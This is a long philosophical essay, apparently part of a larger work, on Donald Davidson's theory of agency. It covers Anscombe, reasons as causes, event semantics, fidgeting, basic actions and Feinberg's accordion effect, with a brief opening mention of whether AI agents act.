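# Davidson on Agency: Basic Actions, Their Effects, and Whether AI Systems Act

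## Deeds, happenings and events

The central problem in the philosophy of action is how actions, such as raising an arm, differ from other events, such as an arm's going up in a spasm. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) gave one of the most influential answers, chiefly in his 1971 essay "Agency". He held that actions are events, that one event can be described in many ways, and that an event is a person's action if that person did it intentionally under at least one description. Philosophers have argued ever since about how to count actions on this view, where an action stops and its effects begin, and how agents are related to the simplest things they do. The same questions now bear on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to send messages, edit files and run commands. One question is whether the program does these things or they only happen in it.

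"Agency" opens with Davidson's account of one morning. The sound of somebody practising the violin wakes him. He dozes, gets up, washes, shaves and goes downstairs, switching off a hall light on the way. He pours some coffee, stumbles on the edge of the dining-room rug and spills the coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Getting up, shaving and going downstairs are plainly deeds, while the waking and the stumble happened to him. He counts the spilling as a deed, although he presumably didn't mean to do it, and dozing as a borderline case. Small changes to the story could alter this classification, since people can stumble on purpose, or turn off a light by brushing against the switch without noticing.

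Grammar is a poor guide to whether someone acted. "I contracted malaria" has an active verb and "I" as its subject, just like "I drugged the sentry", but nobody thinks of catching malaria as a deed. Some verbs do settle the matter, as when you insulted your uncle and so must have been the agent. But if we know only that someone coughed, or rolled out of bed, we can't tell whether they acted. Whenever I raise my arm, my arm goes up, and Wittgenstein asked what remains of the raising once we take the going up away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the classic form of the puzzle.

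### Events as particulars

Davidson assumed that actions form a fairly definite class of events, though he admitted that this oversimplifies. An event in his sense is a particular, a dated happening that occurs once, like the eruption of Vesuvius in 1906. Philosophers call such particulars tokens, as distinct from types. If you shave on Monday and again on Tuesday, there is one type, shaving, and two tokens, each with its own time, causes and effects. You can count Davidson's events, and you can describe the same one in different ways. Someone who wants to explain a catastrophe in a village may redescribe that same event as an avalanche, because there are rough regularities about avalanches (they tend to follow heavy snow on an old, refrozen surface) but no useful ones about catastrophes.

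Roderick Chisholm, another American philosopher, thought that some events happen more than once. In "I dropped a saucer of mud last night and did it again tonight," he took "it" to refer to a single repeatable event. Davidson replied that everyday talk of "the same thing" seldom requires a single entity. If Jones buys a leopard and Smith buys the same thing, they needn't have bought the same leopard. Recurrence may be just one event following a similar one. Davidson conceded that this doesn't refute Chisholm, but it removes one reason for believing in repeatable events.

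Anyone who believes in particular events must still explain when we have one event and when we have two. Sameness of time is not enough, and even adding sameness of place leaves doubts. Jones might catch cold, swim the Hellespont and count his blessings during exactly the same period, and it would take some argument to show that these are a single event. In 1969 Davidson proposed that events are identical if and only if they have exactly the same causes and exactly the same effects. W. V. Quine objected that the proposal is circular, because causes and effects are themselves events, so whoever applies the test must already be able to tell one event from another. Davidson came to agree, but he didn't think this was fatal, since we are no better at giving a general rule for material objects, such as one for counting those in a room. Without an agreed general test, though, he has to argue from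 the case at hand when he claims that two descriptions fit one action.

### Intentional under a description

Oedipus strikes a stranger who, unknown to him, is his father. From "Oedipus struck the stranger" and "the stranger was his father" it follows that Oedipus struck his father. Logicians call a context like this extensional, because swapping two names for the same thing never changes whether the sentence is true. But Oedipus intentionally struck the stranger and did not intentionally strike his father, so adding "intentionally" makes the context intensional. (Intensional, spelled with an "s", is a different word from "intentional", and contexts of belief and knowledge are intensional too.) Yet there was only one blow. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, actions are intentional only "under a description", so the blow was intentional when described as striking the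 stranger but not when described as striking his father.

The idea comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who had a political reason for working it out. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rachael Wiseman argues that we can't understand Anscombe's book on intention apart from that quarrel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she concluded that Truman's defenders had failed to grasp what he had done: in moving a hand, a man may intentionally be directing the deaths of other people.

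In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully answer, "I was not aware I was doing that." A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

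Her main example, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints, is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner hopes that better men will replace them, and he has told the man at the pump all of this. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down and muscles with Latin names contract. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

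In a sense the man is doing all of these things, but the question "Why?" sorts the descriptions of what he does. He is moving his arm to operate the pump, operating the pump to replenish the water supply, and replenishing the water supply to poison the inhabitants. But if asked why he is beating out that rhythm, he may well reply that he hadn't noticed. The descriptions to which the question applies form an order, in which each later one gives an intention with which he does what the earlier ones describe. Anscombe concluded that the man performs one action with several descriptions. Speaks (2009), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, compares the action to a desk that can also be described as the only brown thing in the room and as the thing on which a computer sits. Other philosophers disagree and count a separate action for each thing the man does.

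Knowing that a description is true of what you are doing doesn't make your action intentional under that description. Anscombe imagines that the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anybody, so it falls outside the range of answers she used to define intentional action. She then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by announcing them.

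Anscombe's requirement that agents know, without having to look, what they are intentionally doing has been challenged by an example. Someone pressing hard on a pad may be intentionally making ten carbon copies without knowing whether the ink is reaching the tenth sheet. According to Speaks, this case forces a revision of the requirement. Davidson, who used the same example in "Agency", adopted Anscombe's idea of descriptions but required less knowledge. He held that agents must know what they are doing under some description, which may be only "trying to make ten copies".

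### Reasons as causes

Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that when a reason explains an action, it both justifies and causes the action.

Suppose you flip a switch to turn on the light, and this also alerts a prowler you didn't know was there. You want to turn on the light, and you believe that flipping the switch will do it. Davidson called such a pair a primary reason. It combines a belief with a "pro attitude", his term for desires, moral views, tastes, whims and even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint. More exactly, R can be a primary reason for action A under description d only if R combines a pro attitude towards actions that have a certain property with a belief that A, under d, has that property. The definition includes "under d" because your desire for light explains why you flipped the switch but not why you alerted the prowler, even if the flipping and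 the alerting are the same event.

A primary reason justifies an action only in the thin sense that the agent saw something in its favor. Nobody else has to agree, and the agent may think, even while acting, that the action is a mistake.

Most of Davidson's opponents could accept this much. They were largely followers of Wittgenstein, and they held that giving a reason for an action means redescribing it so that it makes sense, which they distinguished from finding its cause. Anscombe wrote that a motive is not a cause, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is doubtful that she held every view Davidson was attacking. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm. Once we see that he is approaching a turn and knows that he ought to signal, we understand the raising as signalling. Davidson objected that the driver could be approaching a turn and know that he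 ought to signal, yet raise his arm for some other reason. Knowing that he had a reason to signal therefore doesn't tell us whether that was why he raised his arm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he believes he can get both there. Either desire, with its accompanying belief, would justify the trip, but suppose he in fact went for the haircut. On Davidson's view, this is true because the desire for a haircut and its accompanying belief caused him to go, and the desire for a soda did not. Larry had both desires and both beliefs, and each pair fits the action, so neither having the haircut pair nor its fitting the action can make it true that he went for the haircut. Without causation, we have no account of the "because" in "he went because he wanted a haircut".

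Melden argued that reasons could not be causes, because causes and effects must be logically independent and a desire to signal is not logically independent of intentionally signalling. Davidson replied by again distinguishing events from their descriptions. Nothing counts as a sunburn unless the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still separate. Others objected that causes require laws, while we know people's reasons without knowing any laws. Davidson answered similarly that a law may cover the two events under quite different descriptions from the ones we use in giving reasons. Some might also object that desires are states and only events can be causes, but structural defects are states too, and they cause bridges to collapse. Usually an event accompanies the desire anyway, such as the moment when the driver noticed his turn coming up.

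The argument from Larry is best taken as a challenge to find a non-causal way to distinguish the reason someone acted on from a reason they merely had. Some philosophers have tried to do this with conditionals. If Mary would not have eaten the asparagus had it been unhealthy, and would have eaten it even had it not been delicious, then she ate it for her health, and this explanation doesn't mention a cause. The conditionals do separate the two reasons, but they leave open what makes them true, and a causal connection is the obvious candidate. Defenders of this approach answer that the purposive structure of action makes them true, and that this structure doesn't reduce to causes. Davidson himself claimed only that the causal account was the best available because there was no satisfactory alternative. He also denied that a fitting reason plus causation is enough to guarantee that someone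 acted on the reason.

The causal theory became the leading view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that later versions mostly replaced the belief–desire pair with intentions, which guide an action as well as start it. It also reports wide agreement that the theory is a poor basis for a unified account of all action, since it does not fit mental arithmetic, habits or a cat's pounce well.

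### The form of action sentences

In 1963 Davidson spoke freely of two descriptions of the same action. He later admitted that this had made him uneasy, because ordinary sentences about actions don't seem to contain any description of an action. "Sebastian strolled", for example, names Sebastian but doesn't seem to name the stroll. Davidson worked out a solution in "The Logical Form of Action Sentences" (1967) and "The Individuation of Events" (1969), starting from an everyday inference.

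If Sebastian strolled through the streets of Bologna at 2 a.m., then Sebastian strolled through the streets of Bologna. The usual logical notation does not capture this inference, because it gives the longer sentence a three-place predicate, for a person, a location and a time, and the shorter one a different predicate with two places. In the notation, these predicates are as unrelated as "strolled" and "sneezed". The British philosopher Anthony Kenny had drawn attention to the problem. If we treat the shorter sentence as an abbreviation, with an unstated "at some time", we need to know how many unstated places a verb has. A shark can devour Danny by starting at his left foot and working its way up, and there is no obvious limit to how many stages a sentence could list.

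Davidson proposed that verbs of action have one extra place, which the grammar hides, for an event. Write "∃e" for "there is an event e such that". The sentence about Sebastian becomes:

(1) ∃e [Strolled(Sebastian, e) & In(the streets of Bologna, e) & At(2 a.m., e)]

In English: there is an event that was a stroll by Sebastian, that took place in the streets of Bologna, and that was going on at 2 a.m. Suppose (1) is true. Then some event meets all three conditions. Whatever meets three conditions meets any two of them, so we may drop the clause about the time:

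(2) ∃e [Strolled(Sebastian, e) & In(the streets of Bologna, e)]

Dropping the clause about the place as well gives "Sebastian strolled":

(3) ∃e [Strolled(Sebastian, e)]

Each step uses only the elementary rule that "P and Q" entails "P", so the method works for any number of added phrases. The reverse inference fails, as it should. Suppose Sebastian took just two strolls, one through Bologna in the evening and the other in Innsbruck at 2 a.m. Then he strolled in Bologna, and he strolled at 2 a.m., but (1) is false because no single stroll meets all the conditions. To capture this, the clauses must all concern the same thing, and the natural candidate is a stroll. This is Davidson's main reason for thinking that ordinary sentences quantify over events, meaning that they are true only if there are events of the right sort. He knew of no other theory that handled these inferences as well, though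 he didn't claim to have shown that none could.

On this analysis, "Doris capsized the canoe yesterday" is true if she capsized it at least once that day, so the sentence doesn't name a particular capsizing. Likewise, "Brutus stabbed Caesar" and "Brutus killed Caesar" aren't names of actions. One event may make both sentences true, but their logical form doesn't settle whether it does.

Some adverbs don't fit the scheme. Susan swims across the Channel in fifteen hours, which is slow for a crossing but fast for a swim. If her crossing and her swim were the same event, and "slow" were a plain condition on events like "in Bologna", that event would be both slow and not slow. Davidson set such words aside and remarked that adjectives raise the same problem, since a short basketball player can be a tall man.

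"Intentionally" can't be treated as a condition on the event either, but for a different reason. Suppose Jones butters the toast in the bathroom, with a knife, at midnight, having mistaken the toast for his hairbrush. The place, the knife and the hour belong to the event however we describe it, but whether he acted intentionally depends on the description. Davidson therefore removed the word from the list of conditions and applied it to a whole sentence: "It was intentional of Jones that Jones buttered the toast." The words after "that" form an intensional context, while the buttering remains an ordinary event, open to any true description. On this view, intentional actions don't form a class of events. If they did, Oedipus's one blow would have to be both inside and outside the class, since it was intentional under one description and not under another.

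## Davidson's test: an action is intentional under some description

In "Agency", Davidson used intention to pick out the events that are actions, after two simpler ideas had failed. He did so even though intention seems poorly suited to this if intentional actions don't form a class of events.

Davidson considered whether grammar could identify agency. Active verbs are no guide, as "I contracted malaria" showed, and passive verbs aren't much better. "Jones was kicked by me" describes something I did to Jones, but "Smith was outlived by me" means only that Smith died before I did. The nearest thing to a rule Davidson found is that the subject of a passive verb, such as Jones, is not the agent.

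The other idea was to sort verbs into those that imply agency and those that don't. This works for "insult", and for "lie", "cheat" and "assert", which apply only to what people do intentionally. But with verbs like "cough", we need to know more than the verb to tell whether someone acted, and Davidson wanted to find what this extra information has in common across cases.

### Three ways of spilling coffee

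Tripping over a rug is not normally an action, but it is one if you do it on purpose. Davidson held that whatever someone does intentionally is an action, but he denied that every action is something done intentionally. His example was spilling coffee, which can be an action even when the person doesn't do it intentionally.

Suppose I spill my coffee because I mean to. That is an action. Now suppose I empty my cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, and spill coffee. Spilling the coffee is still my action, though I didn't intentionally spill coffee. Finally, suppose I spill the coffee because you jiggle my hand. I can still correctly say "I spilled the coffee", perhaps with an excuse, but the spilling is not my action.

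If I spill my coffee on purpose, thinking it is tea, I intentionally spill the contents of my cup. Those contents were coffee, so spilling them was the same action as spilling the coffee. If the coffee spills because you jiggle my hand, the spilling is not something I do intentionally under any description. I may be holding the cup on purpose, but Davidson has to treat the holding as a different event from the spilling.

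From these cases he drew his test. A person is the agent of an event if and only if some description of what the person did makes it true to say that he or she did it intentionally. For a person x and an event e, we can write this as:

x is the agent of e if and only if there is a description d such that d is true of e, and x did e intentionally under d.

The description d needn't be the one we use when we ask about the event. Davidson's spill at breakfast passes the test, presumably because he reached for the newspaper on purpose and his reaching spilled the coffee. He wasn't entirely happy with the wording, since it refers to descriptions, which are pieces of language. He thought a better version would need a theory of what sentences about belief, desire and intention mean.

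The test also explains why mistakes are actions. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, miscalculate a sum or underestimate a weight. You can pretend to misread the sign, or write down an answer you know is wrong, but then you haven't made the mistake. To make it, you have to fail at something you are trying to do, and Davidson held that nobody can intend to fail (he set Freud's cases aside). But someone who misreads a sign is intentionally reading it, and someone who miscalculates a sum is intentionally calculating it, so each mistake is intentional under another description and passes the test.

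This works best for calculation, which nobody does by accident. It works less well for reading, which can be involuntary. A passenger who can't help reading a billboard may misread it without having intended to read anything. On Davidson's test, that misreading would be something that happened to the passenger.

### Why actions form a class

Hamlet stabs through the arras, a wall hanging, and kills the man behind it, who turns out to be Polonius. As with Oedipus's blow, he did this intentionally under one description and not under the other. Whether Hamlet was the *agent* of the killing, though, has one answer however we describe it:

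1. Hamlet intentionally killed the man behind the arras. By the test, he is the agent of that killing.
2. The man behind the arras was Polonius, so the killing of the man behind the arras was the killing of Polonius.
3. Therefore Hamlet is the agent of the killing of Polonius.

The last step is valid because the test requires only that the act be intentional under *some* description. Redescribing the killing doesn't change the fact that it was intentional under the original description, so Hamlet is still its agent. It still doesn't follow that he intentionally killed Polonius. Being the agent of an event is thus an extensional relation, even though the test for it uses an intensional notion. Davidson could therefore speak without contradiction of a class of actions, though not of a class of intentional actions.

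In another of Davidson's examples, an officer aims a torpedo at a battleship he takes to be the *Tirpitz*, and sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer's attempt to sink the ship he was aiming at was intentional. Davidson identified this attempt with the sinking of the *Bismarck*, and so counted the sinking as the officer's action. Philosophers who think the officer performed several actions can't identify the two, but they can adopt a similar test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, their version says that something is an action if it is either an intentional action or "generated by" one, as alerting a burglar may be generated by turning on a light.

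Davidson argued that the concept of an action need not be hopelessly vague, even though it is hard to say whether knocking over a policeman or deflating someone's ego is an action. He pointed out that each of these phrases gives only one feature of an event. If an event is an action however we describe it, we have no reason to expect that a single feature will tell us whether it is one. Knocking over a policeman may be an action on one occasion and an accident on another.

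The test might also seem to count too much as action. Davidson walked into the dining room intentionally and stumbled on the rug on the way, so the stumble could seem to be part of his intentional walk. He answered that "I tripped" and "I tripped myself" report different events. An intentional movement of his caused him to trip. "I tripped myself" describes that movement by its result, so it reports an action, though he didn't trip himself intentionally. "I tripped" reports only the result, which was a mishap. Anyone who tripped himself must have tripped, but the movement and the tripping are still two events, because one caused the other. This doesn't fit easily with Davidson's earlier remark that tripping is itself an action if you do it on purpose, since the action should then, strictly, be tripping yourself.

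The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty. Suppose a man intentionally causes himself to trip. The movement he makes to bring this about is intentional under the description "causing himself to trip", while the tripping that follows presumably isn't intentional under any description. Yet "he caused himself to trip" is true only if both events occurred, so in a sense both fall "under" the description. Davidson could answer that the phrase describes the movement and only mentions the tripping, much as "Mary's father" describes a man and only mentions Mary. The test needs "under a description" to have this narrower meaning.

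### What the agent has to know

Davidson thought his weak condition on knowledge follows from the test. Agents who do something intentionally under one description must know what they are doing under some description, but not necessarily the same one. The man making ten carbon copies, for example, knows what he is doing under a different description.

The condition came up in a dispute with Chisholm. When you move your finger, you also make certain events happen in your brain, and Chisholm denied that making them happen is something you do. Davidson took Chisholm's reason to be that you normally don't know you are making them happen. He replied that a man who raises his arm intends to do with his body whatever will make the arm go up, and knows that he is doing so. Since the events in his brain and muscles are what make it go up, he knows of them under that description, even if he has never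 heard of the muscles and doesn't know that he has a brain. Likewise, someone tying her shoelaces may be unable to say how her fingers move, but she knows that she is moving them in the way that tying the laces requires. Davidson admitted that such descriptions are usually trivial, and said that their triviality guarantees that there always is one.

In *Intention*, a chapter on Davidson's views, Luca Ferrero asks whether the description under which agents know what they are doing must be one under which they act intentionally. "Making ten copies" can't meet both conditions for the man with the pad. A description that always met both would have to be true of the action even if everything outside the agent's body went wrong. If I press on a stuck switch, I haven't flipped it, intentionally or otherwise, but I have intentionally moved my finger and I know that I have. Ferrero suggests that descriptions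 like "moving my finger" may connect the two conditions, though Davidson never quite said so.

Ferrero also describes an electrician who turns on a light to test a circuit. She can predict that this will illuminate the room but doesn't care whether it does, much like Anscombe's man at the pump, who knows about the poison and is only doing his job. Davidson's account doesn't clearly settle whether she illuminates the room intentionally. She still counts as an agent, because she flipped the switch intentionally and the test requires only one such description.

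### Explaining the obscure by the more obscure

Davidson was not satisfied with the test as an explanation of agency. He wrote that to explain agency by intention is "to analyse the obscure by appeal to the more obscure". He thought this less pointless than people often suppose, but still disappointing. Because the relation between agents and their actions is extensional, he suspected that agency is a simpler notion than intention, and that one should be able to explain it without mentioning intention. In the rest of the essay, he looks for such an explanation in the notion of cause.

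The complaint is milder than it sounds, because Davidson had deliberately set aside his own earlier work on intention. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, states that earlier view as the definition that someone does a thing intentionally if and only if a primary reason for doing it causes her, in the right way, to do it. Together, the test and this definition imply that every action is intentional under some description, and that whatever is intentional under a description has a primary reason that causes it. Fidgeting may be a counterexample to the first claim, and acts of passion to the second.

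### Fidgeting

In 1980 the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy argued that moving your tongue about while thinking and tapping your feet to music are "sub-intentional" actions. As Pears explains the idea in *The Will and the Body*, people do such things because they desire to, but they aren't aware of doing them at the time and so don't do them intentionally. If O'Shaughnessy was right, some actions aren't intentional under any description. He thought a very large proportion of our actions are like this, and that they connect what we do with what simpler animals do.

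Steward (2013), in *Responses*, defends a similar category. The hand tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease is clearly not an action, but she wants to count absent-mindedly tapping along to music as one, together with rubbing one's chin and fiddling with one's jewellery. She had earlier distinguished the tapping from the tremor by our ability to bring the tapping under control at a moment's notice. Christos Douskos objected that we can also hold our breath or breathe more slowly, yet ordinary breathing is not an action. Steward conceded the point, and now suggests that the person is *already* controlling the fiddling, because the fingers go to the jewellery and handle it with some precision. She proposes that such movements are "meant" in a weaker sense than the one in which we mean what we intend, but says she doesn't yet have an account of this weaker sense.

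Davidson has a good reply for some idle acts. *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* gives doodling while on the phone and crossing one's legs as things that people plausibly do intentionally but not for a reason. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Davidson had already considered people who say that they did something "for no reason". He took them to mean that they had no *further* reason beyond wanting to do it. His pro attitudes include even the most passing fancy, such as a sudden desire to touch someone's elbow, so the doodler, who wanted to doodle, did it for a reason.

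Someone who says "Oh, sorry, I didn't realise I was doing it" is a harder case. This is almost exactly the reply that Anscombe takes to show that the question "Why?" doesn't apply. The person also seems to fail Davidson's condition on knowledge, unless they were dimly aware of the movement.

In the second edition of *The Will* (2008), O'Shaughnessy gave up his theory of sub-intentional acts and treated every action as intentional under some description. According to Davenport (2011), in *Feature Book Review*, O'Shaughnessy now found a basic form of intention in humming and finger-drumming, because the person goes along with an inclination, has some unreflective awareness of the activity and can stop it at will. Even someone who moves his tongue absent-mindedly while driving feels it move. Davenport worries that this view may stretch the concept of intention too far, though he thinks distinguishing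 several kinds of intention might help.

O'Shaughnessy, the best-known defender of sub-intentional acts, later changed his mind, but his new argument is not decisive. As Steward had to concede, we can stop breathing for a while, so being able to stop at will can't show that an intention was present. Awareness is a weak sign too, because we can feel a tremor. His remaining point is that the person goes along with an inclination. This is close to Steward's weaker kind of meaning to do something, and it needs explaining just as much. Davenport reports that O'Shaughnessy also denied that "intentional under some description" explains what makes something an action, since it already uses the concept of action.

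It is also risky to defend the test by assuming that a desire lies behind every small movement. Carruthers (2025) argues in *Illusions of Intentionality* that habitual, speeded, skilled and emotion-driven actions often only seem to be intentional. We readily explain them by beliefs and desires, even when they are our own, but he thinks those explanations are illusions. Davidson can't ignore this, because he holds that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. If someone who fidgets says afterwards "I suppose I felt like it", that doesn't show that any such desire caused the fidgeting.

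The causal theory accommodates habits more easily than fidgets. A driver changes gear without thinking about it, but its defenders point out that the theory never required conscious deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that automatic routines serve the agent's larger goals, in this case getting home. Drumming on the wheel at a red light serves no such goal.

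Davidson warned at the start that his approach would set aside large classes of exceptions. If he can't find an intention in the drumming, he can deny that it is an action, or call it borderline, as he did with dozing. But that would group the drumming with the tremor, which seems wrong. These unnoticed but well-controlled movements are the most damaging of the examples against the test.

Replacing intention with something else isn't easy either. John Hyman rejects it as the mark of human action. His list of actions that lack it, quoted in Bianchi's *On Action and Integration* (2025), includes ducking a blow, talking in one's sleep and scowling. Hyman proposes instead that a human being acts when the motor and cognitive systems work in an integrated way. Bianchi objects that running a complex calculation in one's head is an action but doesn't seem to involve the motor system. If we drop the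 motor system from the proposal, it counts mental changes that are not our doing as actions.

### Acts of passion

In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse used the term "arational" for actions such as kicking a table in anger or gouging the eyes out of a picture of a person one hates. According to Scarantino and Nielsen's summary of her view in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, these actions are intentional, but the agent has no reason for doing them, and being in the grip of an emotion explains them better than a belief and a desire would. They satisfy the test in "Agency" because they are intentional. Hursthouse instead challenged Davidson's claim that intentional actions always have primary reasons.

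Davidson had discussed emotions in 1963, writing that a jealous poisoner has a primary reason because he believes, for instance, that the poison will harm his rival. This account doesn't fit the woman with the scissors, who needn't believe that she is hurting anyone. That leaves only her desire to gouge out the eyes in the picture and her belief that she is doing so. Davidson would accept these as a primary reason, since he counted even a yen to drink paint as a pro attitude, though he said himself that wanting to do just what one did gives "minimal information". So he can keep his claim, but here naming the reason adds almost nothing to saying that the action was intentional. This reply doesn't refute Hursthouse's point that the hatred is what explains the action.

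### Omissions and animals

In a footnote in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Davidson included intentional omissions among actions. This is awkward if actions are events, since not answering the phone looks like the absence of an event. He could say that a man who deliberately lets the phone ring is keeping still, and that keeping still is a kind of event. In "Agency" he stretched "bodily movement" to cover standing fast. But forgetting to turn off the stove is harder to treat this way. While I forget the stove I may be intentionally reading a novel, and it would be odd to say that my reading the novel *is* my failing to turn off the stove. On Davidson's test, then, the failure is probably not an action, although people will blame me for it. He can accept that if we can be to blame for things other than our actions.

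Animals are a harder case for Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not. But Davidson held in 1982 that only human beings have the attitudes that intentional action requires, because having them takes language. By his test, then, the cat never acts. One can avoid this conclusion by dropping the language requirement and attributing beliefs and desires to animals whenever that best explains what they do. However, it is often unclear whether that is the best explanation, since a simpler drive may explain a cat's behavior as well as a desire would.

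Davidson could instead limit the test's scope. "Agency" opens by asking which events in the life of a *person* are actions, and the test may cover only agency that involves intentions, which would leave room for simpler kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view of some theorists that even bacteria have a minimal kind of agency, because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings in ways that keep them in existence. But people are animals too. If a cat can act without intending anything, then presumably so can a woman tapping her foot to the radio, and the test fails for persons as well.

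## Davidson's argument that doing one thing by doing another is a single action

Davidson first used intention to pick out actions, then looked to causation for a mark of agency that didn't mention intention. Suppose I poison a man's grapefruit and he dies. I am the agent of a killing because something I did caused his death. On Davidson's view, "I caused his death" is short for "some act of mine caused his death". Ordinary causation between events therefore explains how people can be agents of things that happen outside their bodies. But it can't explain all of agency. I killed the man by putting poison in his food, and perhaps I did that by moving my hand, but eventually we reach something I didn't do by doing anything else. Davidson called such actions primitive, and most philosophers call them basic.

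When a person does something by means of a basic action, has the person performed one action or two? Brutus killed Caesar by stabbing him. The stabbing caused Caesar's death, but the killing is not the death, since Brutus did the killing and the death happened to Caesar. The remaining question is whether the killing and the stabbing are the same action. Davidson had said that such actions are the same in 1963, about the man who alerts a prowler, and again in 1967, about a man who points a gun, pulls the trigger and shoots someone. As Pfeifer (1989) quotes him in *Actions and Other Events*, Davidson found it hard to imagine a coherent theory of action that didn't allow one action to have several descriptions. We constantly redescribe what people do in order to give a motive ("I was getting my revenge"), an outcome ("I killed him") or a verdict ("I did the right thing"). But this is more a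 reason for wanting the identity to hold than an argument that it does. Pfeifer finds it difficult to discern any argument for it in Anscombe, but Davidson offered one in "Agency".

### Danto and Feinberg

Davidson was arguing against two American philosophers, Arthur Danto and Joel Feinberg. In papers of 1963 and 1965, Danto distinguished basic acts, such as moving a hand, from the acts they cause, such as moving a stone. Pears, in *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, quotes Danto's 1965 definition, which counts an action as basic if and only if no other action by the same agent causes it.

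Critics soon found faults in this definition, and Pears lists three. If I put my razor on a high shelf on Monday, I cause myself to reach up for it on Tuesday, yet the reaching is still basic. If I lift my right arm with my left hand, I cause the right arm to go up, but its going up is not itself an action. And sometimes we do one thing by doing another although neither causes the other. When someone in an audience raises a hand to ask a question, the raised hand counts as the signal by convention, rather than causing the signal as a separate event.

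Feinberg drew a similar distinction in "Action and Responsibility" (1965). Smiling and moving a finger are normally simple acts, because we don't do them by doing something else. But someone who is angry may have to make herself smile, and then even smiling is complex. Feinberg considers opening a door causally complex because I can do it only by means of an earlier action that makes the door open, whereas moving a finger requires "no prior causal activity" (quoted in Fink, *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, 2011). Fink takes both philosophers to hold that the simple act causes the complex one. On this view, if I open a door by moving my arm, I perform two actions, and moving my arm causes my opening the door.

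### The accordion effect

If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, we can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him. Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because we can describe what Peter did so as to include more or fewer of its consequences, as a player stretches or squeezes an accordion.

Davidson's example is again the man who alerts a prowler. He moves his finger, which flicks a switch, and a light comes on. Each effect of the movement gives us another thing he did, so he lit up the room and alerted the prowler, whether or not he intended to. It is enough that he moved his finger and that this was intentional under some description. Davidson's rule is that "an agent causes what his actions cause".

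Feinberg's own version was narrower. He required a specific verb for causing the result, as "kill" means causing a death. If I run a stop light and cause an accident, English has no verb "to accident", so on his view there is no accordion effect. The American philosopher Michael Bratman found this dependence on vocabulary artificial. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, explains it by Feinberg's purpose. Feinberg wanted to show that ordinary statements about what people did ascribe responsibility, even when nobody is at fault, and he did this by uncovering the causal claim in a verb like "kill". In "Peter caused Paul's death" that claim is already explicit. Fockner concludes that Feinberg "simply played Davidson's accordion backwards". This explains the missing verbs well, but is less helpful with another of Feinberg's exceptions, that causing someone to move his finger is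 not the same as moving his finger. Davidson admitted a similar exception in a footnote: if Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford.

The effect occurs only if there is an action. Suppose a naval officer presses a button, thinking it will summon a steward with a cup of tea, but it fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the *Bismarck*. If a wave had thrown him against the button, he would not be the agent of the sinking, although the consequences would be the same. What the agent intends can be quite remote from what happens. Someone who tells a companion "your bat is on hackwards" may offend him without meaning to offend, to say those words, or to move his mouth in the way that produced them. He still spoke the words and offended his companion.

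Davidson thought that the accordion effect, in which we attribute the remote effects of an action to whoever performed it, applies only to agents. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, then Jones broke the window. We don't say that the bat broke it, although the bat's movement also caused the breakage. We do say that the ball broke it, but Davidson took this to be short for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage.

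This is too strict. If a storm brings down a tree, the tree brings down a power line and the town goes dark, we can say that the storm blacked out the town. In *MAKING Metaphysics*, Byrne gives pairs of cases in which it matters how an inanimate thing brings about its effect. If the wind buffets a branch until it snaps, the wind breaks the branch. If the wind upsets a bear, and the bear jumps on the branch until it snaps, the wind has caused the branch to break but hasn't broken it. The same distinction applies to people. If Annie shuts her door against a flood and the water runs into Ben's house instead, she has caused his house to flood but hasn't flooded it. In *Agents and their actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) go further than Byrne and hold that there are inanimate agents.

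Davidson may still be right that we trace long chains of effects back to people more readily than to bats. But he also remarked that when we call someone the agent of something, we are typically accusing them or holding them responsible. This suggests that the accordion effect comes at least as much from our interest in whom to blame as from the nature of action.

Davidson called the accordion effect a mark of agency, because one way to find out whether an event was an action is to ask whether we can attribute its effects to a person. He denied that it is an analysis of agency. It works only in some cases, and it can't explain what makes a basic action an action, since we can attribute the effects of a man's finger movement to him only if moving the finger was already something he did.

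### What the accordion stretches

Feinberg wrote that we can "puff out an action to include an effect". J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher, had similarly written that a term for what someone did can cover a smaller or larger stretch of events. Davidson found two incompatible ideas in these remarks, that opening the door and startling Paul are the same action and that this action stretches to include its effect. An action that stretches lasts longer, and one event can't have two lengths. So either these are different actions, or the action is not what stretches. Fockner doubts that Feinberg thought actions themselves stretch, because Feinberg also called this stretching a feature of our language.

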